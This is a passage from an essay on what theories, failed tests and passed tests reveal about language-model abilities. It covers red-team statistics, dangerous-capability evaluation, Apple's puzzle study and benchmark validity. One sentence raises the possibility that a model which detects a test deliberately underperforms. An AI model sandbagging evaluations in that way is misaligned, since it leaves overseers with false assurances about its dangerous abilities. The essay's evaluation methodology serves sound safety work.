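Some critics of language models predict failure from a different kind of theory, which holds that transformers only interpolate. On this view, a model handles a new case by its resemblance to cases in the training data, so it should fail whenever the nearest examples point to the wrong answer.

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, built a task around a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray withheld one entry by never scoring the model's prediction where that pattern occurred.

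Suppose the missing entry is 111, which should give 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell are 110, 101 and 011, and all of them give 0. The three that differ in two cells give 1, and 000, which differs in all three, gives 0. If the prediction is a weighted vote over these patterns, and closer ones get at least as much weight as more distant ones, the right answer can never win. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods that predict from similarity.

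The model can still learn the missing entry from its effect on later rows. Gray trained a two-layer transformer to predict four successive steps, using its prediction for each step as the input to the next. A wrong value where the hidden pattern occurs leads to wrong values in the following row, and training scores some of those. Two steps contain more than enough information, with about 31 equations for every 12 or 13 unknown cells.

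After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had found the missing entry. Gray then trained for 220 passes on patterns that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. In two fully successful models, Gray fitted a formula to the network's output and confirmed that it computed the odd-number rule.

Feeding predictions forward was essential. On a related rule with 32 entries, 8 of them hidden, all ten runs succeeded when the model passed on its predicted probabilities. Only one succeeded when it rounded them to 0 or 1 first, and none did when it predicted a single step. (The proof that similarity must fail does not cover this second rule.)

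A defender of the interpolation view could reply that deep networks interpolate between internal representations rather than raw inputs. In Gray's successful models, simple similarity-based methods could often recover the right answer from the activations after the last layer. Gray responds that those activations contain the answer because the transformer has already computed it, and that nobody could design such a representation without knowing the missing entry. This seems right, but it also shows that the interpolation view rules out little if its defenders can choose the representation afterwards.

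Gray cautions that the result comes from tiny networks and artificial data, that many runs failed, and that the proof holds only for the pure odd-number rule. In a second experiment, on chains of operations such as AND and OR, the model had to handle a pair of operations missing from its training. It got between 28% and 73% right on the four pairs Gray studied most closely, but no proof rules out that it did so through similarity to training examples. The work refutes the claim that a transformer can never learn a rule entry it wasn't shown. It leaves open whether language models learn rules this way from ordinary text, where the consequences of a wrong guess are far noisier.

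### Predictions made before the tests

A theory earns more trust if its supporters make predictions before the results are known. Four published predictions from 2020 to 2025 are specific enough to compare with later evidence. They are not a random sample, so the share that came true does not show how often theoretical predictions come true in general. People remember bold predictions, researchers test the ones they find interesting, and the evidence on three of the four comes from experiments by Altabaa and colleagues.

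The best-known argument for a theoretical limit is from 2020, when the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually starts replying in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. But when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has no useful advice, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

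Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, how to fend off a bear with sticks, and its replies were no help. Current chatbots give relevant advice. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas a language model trains on a vast amount of writing about bears, sticks and weapons. From that much text, a program can learn that sticks have weight and that rope can tie them together, without encountering either.

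The bear example therefore failed as a prediction about behaviour. The broader claim, that a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning, is harder to judge. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, so they can reply that good advice about bears does not show a grasp of meaning. They can also reply that chatbots are now trained on human rankings and often on images, which goes beyond form. Both replies are fair, but the bear example was supposed to show where the lack of meaning would cause a model to fail, and without it the claim no longer predicts any particular wrong answer.

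Hahn and Rofin predicted in 2024 that transformers would have trouble learning any function whose average sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the input, with parity as the standard example. Two years later, transformers failed parity in all three experiments, as predicted. They scored poorly even on their training examples, which fits the proposed cause. This success is limited, because researchers had studied transformers' difficulty with parity since at least 2020, so the theory partly explained a known failure. The theory also predicts difficulty on only one of the nine tasks it covers, and small transformers failed three of the other eight.

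A theory of length generalisation has made more accurate predictions. In 2025 Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner, which picks the simplest transformer that fits all the short inputs, will also succeed on long ones if a suitable version of C-RASP can express the task. Real training differs from this idealisation, but in the length experiment the predictions based on C-RASP were correct for 5 of the 7 tasks classed as easy and 8 of the 9 classed as hard.

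One of the five was a surprise. C-RASP can check a string with one type of bracket by counting, however deeply the brackets nest. Only one of the 27 designs generalised to 256 pairs, and it did so on just one of its five runs. That design had no positional encoding, as the basic C-RASP construction assumes.

Schnabel and colleagues' prediction of the same year was half right. They proposed BAPO as a model of where language models run out of internal bandwidth. In this model, wherever the input is split, the earlier part can pass on only a short summary and a few selected tokens. A task is easy if a summary of fixed size and a fixed number of tokens are enough for inputs of every length, and hard otherwise.

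On pretrained models, all six of BAPO's predictions of failure were right and nine of its eleven predictions of success were wrong. The six correct predictions are weak evidence for the theory, because models failed 15 of the 17 tasks, and six tasks picked at random would all be failures about 40% of the time. The nine errors are more informative. BAPO limits how much information moves but not how much computation is done on it, so it treats a task as easy even when the computation is too much for the model. Schnabel is one of the three researchers who ran the 2026 comparison, so he was publishing results that count against his own theory.

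McCoy and colleagues also correctly predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks and improbable answers, as their tests of GPT-4 confirmed. Like C-RASP's predictions about length generalization, this prediction concerns what training tends to produce and not only what the architecture allows.

### What would settle the question

Theorists would provide better evidence by registering their predictions before anyone runs the test. They would name the tasks, the models, the input lengths, the prompt and the pass mark, and state how well a simple rule such as "always predict failure" should do. Someone else could draw the tasks at random from a long list, so that nobody could favour tasks that make a theory look good.

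Most of the predictions in the 2026 comparison are theorems, which leave little room for adjustment after the fact. There was more room in the choice of tasks, sizes and pass mark, all of which the same team chose. Altabaa and colleagues offer their tasks and table of predictions as a testbed for new theories. An obvious use would be to register a forecast for the next generation of models.

Registration would show which theories work, but the errors so far already suggest that theories need to account for how a model is trained. Small transformers failed to learn whether a network contains a particular link when the researchers scored only the final answer. When they put the question before the list of links and scored the model's verdict on every link, the same architecture succeeded at every size except 128, where its best score was 87%. A theory of what the architecture can express cannot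 predict the effect of scoring more answers, because the scoring doesn't change the set of possible weights.

Gray's network likewise went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding with longer training. A theory of learning would have to predict how many passes through the data a task needs, which position encoding suits it, and how often a run will fail by chance. Of the seven theories, only sensitivity deals with learning, and it applies only to functions of bits. For a commercial model, a theory of learning would also need to take account of the training data, which most developers keep secret.

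## Whether failed tests show that a model cannot do something

Theories are poor at predicting where commercial models will fail, so most people who say a language model can't do something point to a test it failed. Failures are harder to interpret than successes. Once a chatbot has multiplied two twenty-digit numbers correctly, later failures can't show that it never does. But if it gets the product wrong, it might have succeeded with a better prompt, a calculator, more space to work through the steps or a second attempt.

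Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't establish an upper limit on what a system can do. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have got the best performance out of a model, and further training or a new harness may let it pass tests it failed before.

*Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out how developers could argue that an AI system is safe, holds that failed tests can strongly support a claim of inability if the model falls far short. Its example is GPT-2, which nobody expects to cause a catastrophe because it does badly at everything a catastrophe would require. The margin has to be large because someone may build a better harness for the model after release. The paper rates the argument as weak for future systems, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities.

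A failed test is good evidence that a model can't do something only if the model would probably have passed if it could. That depends on how many times the testers tried and how good their method was.

### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose that a model has the same chance p of success on every attempt at a task, in a fixed set-up, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. If testers see n failures and no success, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above the value of p that solves

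(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The solution is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It means that 300 failures in a row rule out success rates above about 1%, the counterpart of the earlier calculation for 300 correct answers in a row.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. The second column below gives Kaur's figures for how many attempts are needed with no successes. The third follows from the same formula.

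| Success rate to rule out | Attempts needed, all failures | Chance that a user with that rate succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 1% |

Even if a model succeeds at a task only 0.1% of the time, someone who can try 1,000 times will probably succeed. To be 95% confident that such a user has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, testers would need to see about 58,400 failures in a row. Rare successes matter a lot in breaking into a computer, because the attacker knows when an attempt has worked, but little in multiplication, where a user who gets one right product in 1,000 can't tell which one it is.

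In a 2026 conference paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose that evaluators choose a threshold success rate in advance and test whether the model's true rate is below it. They also propose that evaluators compare, after each attempt, how probable the results so far would be at a dangerous rate and at a safe one, and stop testing once the comparison is decisive. When the ability is absent, stopping early reduces the average number of attempts by up to 40%.

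Testing many abilities further raises the number of attempts needed. If a model has ten dangerous abilities, each with a success rate of 0.1%, and evaluators make 2,995 attempts at each, they have a 5% chance of missing any particular one but a 40% chance of missing at least one. The simplest way to keep the overall chance of a miss to 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which allows each of the ten tests a 0.5% chance and so requires about 5,300 attempts per ability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that several widely cited reports of absent abilities had too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

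Kaur also defends clean results, runs without a single harmful output. Suppose that a model produces harmful output either 1% of the time or 0.5% of the time, and that 520 prompts produce none. This result is about 14 times more probable at the lower rate, so it is substantial evidence for that rate. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times more probable at the lower rate. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result reduces the odds of the higher rate by less than half if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is again half of it.

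Kaur adds that, with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output whenever the higher rate is above about 0.13%. If the higher rate is 1%, for example, one would expect about five harmful outputs, so seeing just one also favours the lower rate. Kaur notes that one harmful output stops counting against the model once the higher rate passes about 0.27%. This comparison assumes that the model does produce harmful output, at one of two rates. On whether a model can produce such output at all, Kaur agrees that one reproducible case is strong evidence, while a clean result barely changes the odds however many prompts it covers.

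### Whether the method would have found the ability

The rule of three assumes that the set-up stays fixed, so evaluators can't use it to predict what a better method would achieve. If a prompt requires a format the model can't produce, 300,000 failures show only that the prompt doesn't work.

Kaur's remedy is to ask how often a testing method finds an ability that is there. Suppose a team of experts spends a week trying to get a model to break into a practice network, and such a campaign detects the ability 90% of the time if the model has it and wrongly reports a success 10% of the time if it doesn't. A failed campaign then divides the odds that the model has the ability by nine (0.1/0.9 = 1/9), so a belief of 50% drops to 10%. A second failed campaign by a separate team lowers it to about 1%. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as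 much evidence as one such campaign, if it had to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 0.05%.

These rates are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how strong the method is. If a campaign would find the ability only 15% of the time when it is present, and never raises a false alarm, a failure lowers the estimated probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 46%.

Evaluators can estimate the first rate by running the same campaign on a model they know has the ability. Kaur calls this a positive control. She reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their methods succeed on these models. The estimate may be too high if the ability is easier to elicit from the reference model than from the model under test.

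Testers must also count trials correctly. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one campaign, not 100 independent trials. Fixed prompts aren't fully independent either when many come from one template. If each template yields 25 prompts and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of prompts by 3.4, so 2,995 failures count as roughly 880 independent ones.

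Most tests of dangerous abilities use a safer task in place of the real one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failing the safer task shows inability only if any model that could do the real task could also do the safer one. A model that can't find a new flaw in a web server might still get in with a stolen password. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify claims about misuse, where evaluators only have to get more out of a model than criminals could. For example, evaluators can fine-tune a model (train it further on the task) and use a version without safety training. For a system that acts on its own, evaluators would have to find nearly everything it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that they have. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) agrees that current tests generally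 can't yet rule out a given harmful ability.

All of these calculations also assume that the model does its best, and a model that detects a test might deliberately underperform.

### Why a model with the ability can fail

A student who knows the material can still fail an exam through nerves. Psychologists therefore distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability to do it under ideal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that researchers readily use this distinction to question whether a language model that passes a test is competent, but seldom to question whether one that fails lacks competence. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of "auxiliary factor" that can make a competent model fail.

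A model can fail a test because the test makes an extra demand unrelated to the ability in question. Hu and Frank tested whether models distinguish the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". The models often did worse when asked which sentence was better than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. To answer the question, a model has to make a judgement about grammar as well as be sensitive to it.

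It is often unclear which of a test's demands are extra to the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues found that models could complete patterns of letters as well as people could. When Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet, performance fell, and they took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the new version requires counting positions in the unfamiliar alphabet, which models do badly without a code interpreter.

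A model may also fail a test because of a limit on how much computation it can use before it answers. Many reasoning models do better on hard problems when testers allow them more tokens. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal computation without generating text. They gave it a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big. After more repetitions, with the same weights and question, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

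Interference inside the network can also make a model fail a test. In the addition experiments by Nanda and colleagues, memorised answers kept test scores low even after the network had developed much of a general procedure for addition.

The danger in this approach is that a defender of a model can excuse any failure by naming some extra demand in the test. The excuse is worth taking seriously only if someone removes the demand and performance recovers. Even then, if a model completes letter patterns only with a code interpreter, the original failure is still good evidence about what the model can do without one.

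ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, provides a recent example of a large recovery. People can solve all of the puzzles. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% on a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context (the text it can read as it works).

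Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that Astra lacked something needed for the rest of the benchmark, but it got nearly full marks with different software around it. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models, which is reasonable because a shared harness prevents a company from winning with better software. But a shared harness may not get the best from any model, so estimating what one model can do requires a different test.

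### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published perhaps the best-known argument from failed tests to a limit on reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make gradually harder:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
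- Checker Jumping: swap the red and blue checkers at opposite ends of a row by sliding and jumping.
- River Crossing: get actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

The researchers tested several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two DeepSeek models and o3-mini. They took 25 samples per puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move and counted a solution as failed if any move was wrong.

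On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point, the reasoning models wrote shorter reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left. Even giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

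The sample of 25 is enough to show that the success rate falls steeply, but not that the model cannot solve the puzzles. With no success in 25 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 11%, and at that rate a user would have about an even chance of success within six attempts. Testing more puzzle sizes can lower this limit. If a model fails all 25 attempts at each of four successive sizes, and larger puzzles are never easier, the 100 failures together limit its success rate on the largest size to about 3%.

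All-or-nothing scoring also makes the fall in accuracy look steeper. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks, which take at least 255 moves. If its errors were independent, it got about 99.3% of moves right. At that rate it would solve about 3% of puzzles with nine disks and 0.1% of those with ten, so a small, constant error rate would look like a sudden collapse. But a constant error rate can't explain all the results. Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks, yet got past move 100 with ten. It also solved almost every puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed by about the fourth move of an 11-move River Crossing puzzle.

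### The dispute over length and impossible puzzles

Some of the original tests required more text than the models could write. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the chatbot Claude Opus, estimates that each move takes about ten tokens.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens at ten per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
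| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could list the moves for 13 disks or more, however well it understood the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues accepted this concern about the largest puzzles and removed those with more than 12 disks.

The objection doesn't explain the collapse at eight or nine disks, where the list of moves takes up less than a tenth of the limit. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But Shojaee and colleagues found that, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. Saving space could explain why a model stops at move 45, but not why it makes an illegal move there.

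Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, although on too few trials for a firm conclusion. This shows that the models can supply the algorithm, but not that they can carry it out. Programs for Tower of Hanoi are also so common that a model could have memorised one. Shojaee and colleagues say that they excluded tools because they wanted to test whether models can follow the steps themselves. The two sides were testing different abilities, so both results can be correct.

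Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is stronger. Some of the original puzzles had six or more pairs of actors and agents and a boat that holds three people, which makes them unsolvable. Even a model with perfect reasoning would score zero on them, so the failures are no evidence about the models. Shojaee and colleagues now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They reply that their conclusion still holds because models mostly fail from three pairs onwards, and puzzles with three to five pairs can be solved.

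According to Lawsen, the Blocks World prompt required the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any solution at all, although the checking program accepted both. But the prompt printed in the revised paper requires only a sequence of moves.

One of Apple's own checks shows how much a failure can depend on the set-up. Critics had suggested that the models failed because they pick each token partly at random, which gives a long answer many chances to go wrong. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness switched off. It still collapsed, so randomness wasn't the cause. But in Blocks World it now collapsed at 4 blocks. With the usual randomness, it had solved 44.1% of the 4-block puzzles and didn't collapse until 30 blocks. Someone who had tested it only without randomness would have put the model's limit far too low.

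### What the retests found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size. To remove the problem of length, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model that took turns and discussed their moves did worse. They struggled from four disks onwards and often moved back and forth without end.

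These results support the Apple paper on Tower of Hanoi, since the model failed even when each answer was short. One critic of the paper, whose posts VentureBeat reported in June 2025, argued that splitting the task into smaller steps made models do worse because they lacked a memory of their earlier moves and strategy. In principle a model needs neither, because each legal position of the disks has exactly one shortest route to the goal, which determines the best next move. A model might still follow that route more reliably with its earlier working in view.

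In River Crossing, by contrast, when given only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. This pattern supports the claim by Shojaee and colleagues that a boat for four changes the nature of the puzzle. A larger boat leaves so many safe moves that the solver can repeat a simple routine. Gemini's success therefore refutes any claim that reasoning models can't produce long error-free plans, but not the claim that they have trouble when few moves are safe.

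*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which analyses the same four puzzles, likewise argues that length is only one of three properties that limit what a model can learn. The others are the number of possible moves and how local each move's effects are.

Apple's team also didn't test people, as VentureBeat's reporter pointed out. Many people who understand Tower of Hanoi would make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves, especially without pencil and paper, and few of us would conclude that those people can't reason.

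The Apple results are good evidence that several 2025 models, working without tools, rarely wrote out hundreds of Tower of Hanoi moves without an error. They are much weaker evidence of a barrier to reasoning in general, because the models' limits varied so much with the puzzle and the set-up. They also can't show what later models will do.

### Decisions without proof of inability

A developer about to release a model can't wait for proof that the model lacks a dangerous ability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High in its safety framework. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls.

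This statement is about OpenAI's evidence and doesn't claim that Astra had the ability. It makes sense as a reason for caution because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Under Kaur's rule, the developer should release the model only if the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1 to 100. If the odds start out even, and a dangerous model gives a harmful result in 1% of attempts and an acceptable model in 0.5%, reaching those odds takes 915 attempts without a harmful result. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes 92,097. A developer that can't run that many tests should act as though the danger may be real, even if it thinks the model is probably safe.

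On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Unlike the August statement, the designation is a positive claim. A company can support a positive claim with successes, so it no longer has to decide how much weight to give its failed attempts to find the ability.

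Taken strictly, the standard "cannot rule out" applies to almost any ability of almost any capable model. A company could therefore use it to justify restricting whatever it liked, or drop it whenever a release was urgent. The standard is much more useful if the developer has stated in advance which tests, and how many failures, would be enough to rule the ability out.

### Getting better evidence from failures

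Failed tests, however many there are, cannot show that a model would fail in every set-up. Showing that requires a proof based on the model's architecture, which is what theorists seek. Evaluators can support a narrower claim, such as that a team with a stated budget and set of tools would succeed in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. To do so, they would set the threshold and the number of attempts in advance, check that every task has a solution and that the output limit is long enough for the model to write it, and run the same method on a model known to have the ability.

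They could also measure how success changes with effort. If better prompts, more tokens, new tools and fine-tuning each raise the score, the model can probably still do considerably better. If ten times the effort makes no difference, and a separate team using its own methods also fails, it becomes much more plausible that the model cannot do the task. The Astra scores on ARC-AGI-3 show the risk of stopping too soon, since one change of harness added 37 points.

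A useful experiment with the Apple puzzles would give one model hundreds of solvable puzzles of each size and record its accuracy on each move as well as on whole solutions. It would vary the prompt, the token limit, the randomness and the number of moves per request, and give the same puzzles to people with and without paper. If the model kept failing at about eight disks under all these conditions while people with paper did not, Apple's explanation would be much more convincing. The critics' explanation would be much more convincing if the point of failure moved whenever the set-up changed, as it did in Blocks World.

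## Whether passed tests show a general ability

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine, now known as Blockhead, that converses by looking up stored replies. Its programmers fix a length for the test, say one hour, and write down every sensible conversation that people could type in that time. When the tester types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies are as sensible as the programmers could make them, but Block thought it obvious that the machine has no intelligence of its own. He concluded that intelligent conversation does not prove that its source is intelligent.

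No language model works like this, because the table would be far too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 to the power of 128, or about 10^601, different prompts of 128 tokens, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 10^128 prompts. Gilestro points out in *The Mimicry Trap* that one capable model, Llama 3.1 70B, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which is 30 to 100 times less than the text it trained on. It therefore can't store even its training data in full. Its 1.1 trillion bits are also too few for a table of all 125 trillion three-token prompts.

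A model could still answer some questions from a stored table. The products of all pairs of whole numbers up to 999 would take up about 2.5 megabytes. A model with that table would get full marks on any test of three-digit multiplication but might fail completely at four digits. A model could also have learned rules that work on most ordinary questions but fail on unusual ones. Gilestro accepts that models memorise particular benchmark questions and rare facts, and that compressing text is not the same as understanding it. For example, gzip compresses files by exploiting repetition, without understanding their contents.

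Arguments about Blockhead often confuse whether a system's mechanism matters to what it can do with whether the mechanism is evidence about untested cases. A model with a stored table of all three-digit products multiplies three-digit numbers reliably, and a customer who needs only those products has no reason to care how it gets them. But finding the table would be very useful to someone who wants to know about four-digit numbers and can't test them yet. A general ability covers far more cases than anyone can test, so we need to know how strongly a passed test supports conclusions about the untested ones.

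### What a finite number of tests can certify

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) proves that testers can estimate a model's average performance but in general cannot certify that the model follows a rule on every input.

An average success rate is relatively easy to establish, because a tester who draws cases at random can estimate it without knowing anything about how the model works, as the accounting firm did with its invoices. Wu and colleagues extend this method to a model that will work in several settings. Suppose the firm has two clients, one whose invoices are 80% printed and 20% handwritten, and one with the reverse proportions. The firm can test one sample that is half printed and half handwritten, then reweight the results for each client. For the client with mostly printed invoices, each printed one counts 1.6 times and each handwritten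 one 0.4 times.

Reweighting makes the estimates less precise, so the sample has to be larger. For m settings, an allowed error of ε and a chance δ that some estimate misses by more than that, the number of tests needed is at most proportional to

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

V measures how much the settings differ from the best shared sample. For the two clients, V is 0.36, so reweighting requires a sample about a third larger. If the settings share no cases, 1 + V equals m, and the firm gains nothing over testing each setting separately.

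Claims about every input are much harder to support. Suppose that one model multiplies all pairs of ten-digit numbers correctly, and another does the same except on a single pair picked at random. Trying a quarter of all the pairs would take around 640,000 years at a million per second, and a tester who did so would still have a 75% chance of missing the pair that the second model gets wrong. In that case the two models give identical answers, so any verdict based on those answers is wrong for one of the models. If the tester is equally likely to have been given either model, the verdict will be wrong at least 37.5% of the time.

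The theorem covers any number of errors. Suppose that the inputs are strings of n bits, and that a tester wants to know how many of them the model gets wrong, to within M. No method that uses T tests can guarantee a success rate of two thirds if

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^n / 4

This holds even if the tester chooses each test after seeing the earlier answers. Setting M to zero gives the case with one bad pair. The limit is much weaker for a looser claim. If M is 1% of all inputs, the theorem rules out only methods that use 12 tests or fewer. It therefore doesn't conflict with the earlier calculation that 300 correct answers in a row are decent evidence of an error rate below 1%.

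Wu and colleagues assume that the tester cannot look inside the model. They also require the method to work for every model in a large class. In their proof, this class is all Boolean circuits up to a certain size. They expect the same result for transformers but have not proved it.

Training may never produce a model that multiplies perfectly except on one random pair, and a tester who knew this could certify much more. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, each of which indicates whether an odd number of bits in certain positions are 1. Any two of these functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the tester knows that the model computes some parity function, a wrong one has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten random tests. To infer a rule from passed tests, a tester therefore needs to know which wrong procedures the model might have learned. For a language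 model, that knowledge would have to come from a theory of training or from examining the model's internals.

### What it would mean to measure reasoning

"Reasoning" is much vaguer than "multiplying ten-digit numbers". Nobody can list the cases that "reasoning" covers, so a tester can't sample from them or say what an error rate over all of them would mean. Psychologists have the same problem when they try to establish the construct validity of tests for people. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what makes a test valid.

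| Account | A test of reasoning is valid if | Difficulty with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (Borsboom) | Reasoning exists in the test-taker, and differences in it cause differences in scores | Researchers have found mechanisms mainly for narrow skills such as addition |
| Inferential (Messick and Kane) | Evidence supports the conclusions that people draw from the scores | The account gives little help in saying what reasoning is |
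| Network (Cronbach and Meehl) | Scores relate to scores for other abilities as a theory of reasoning predicts | The best-supported theories describe people |

Freiesleben prefers the network account, in which a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from its links to particular tasks and to other abilities. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists have worked out many of these links for humans. The theory puts narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing a number sequence, judging a syllogism or planning several steps ahead. It puts broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, above them, and a general factor at the top. The general factor represents the tendency of people who are strong in one ability to be strong in others.

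A researcher who followed this account would write down the expected links before building any test of reasoning. She would then build a test for each narrow task, such as number sequences, and check that two independent tests of the same task rank models similarly. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the task scores. If a company wanted to use that score to choose a model for filling in tax forms, she would also check that it predicts how well models fill them in. Finally, she would check across many models that reasoning scores correlate with working memory scores and are largely unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence, which Freiesleben uses as an example of a separate ability.

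This approach is useful because data can contradict a claim of generality. If sequence and planning scores correlated at 0.9 across models, sequence scores would account for 81% of the variation in planning scores, and a tester could use one to predict the other. At a correlation of 0.5, they would account for only 25%, and treating the two tasks as tests of one ability would be misleading.

The data may already contradict the theory of human abilities. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, though the two are correlated in people. Either the tests are poor or the theory doesn't fit language models, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would often suspect the tests first, because machine-learning researchers have only recently begun to check benchmarks in this way.

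Borsboom objects that correlations are never enough to show what a test measures. Freiesleben replies that they are at least necessary, because they would be there if reasoning did cause the scores. The correlations also describe a population of models, and a new model that a company trained in an unusual way might not fit the pattern. More capable models tend to do better at almost everything, so it is easy to find two scores that rise together. The harder test of the theory is whether reasoning varies independently of abilities that are supposed to be separate from it.

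### Good scores without the expected ability

Even a well-designed test misleads if the model has seen the answers. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 150 of a benchmark's 500 problems and can solve 60% of the rest. It scores 72%, but would score only 60% on new problems. Faulty scoring can make the distortion worse. If the scoring program rejects correct answers that differ from the official one, a model that memorised the official answer passes, while a model that worked out a different correct answer fails.

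Gilestro thinks critics are right to ask how much of a score comes from overlap between the test and the training data, since evaluators can find out by using problems written after the model's training or by searching the training data. But some critics dismiss every good result by saying the answer was probably somewhere in the training data. Gilestro replies that human mathematicians also learn from solved problems, and nobody asks them to prove they never saw a similar one.

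Memorised answers can't explain the results of an experiment on planetary orbits by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each a list of the positions of planets at regular intervals. The model learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had never seen. (Its R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999.)

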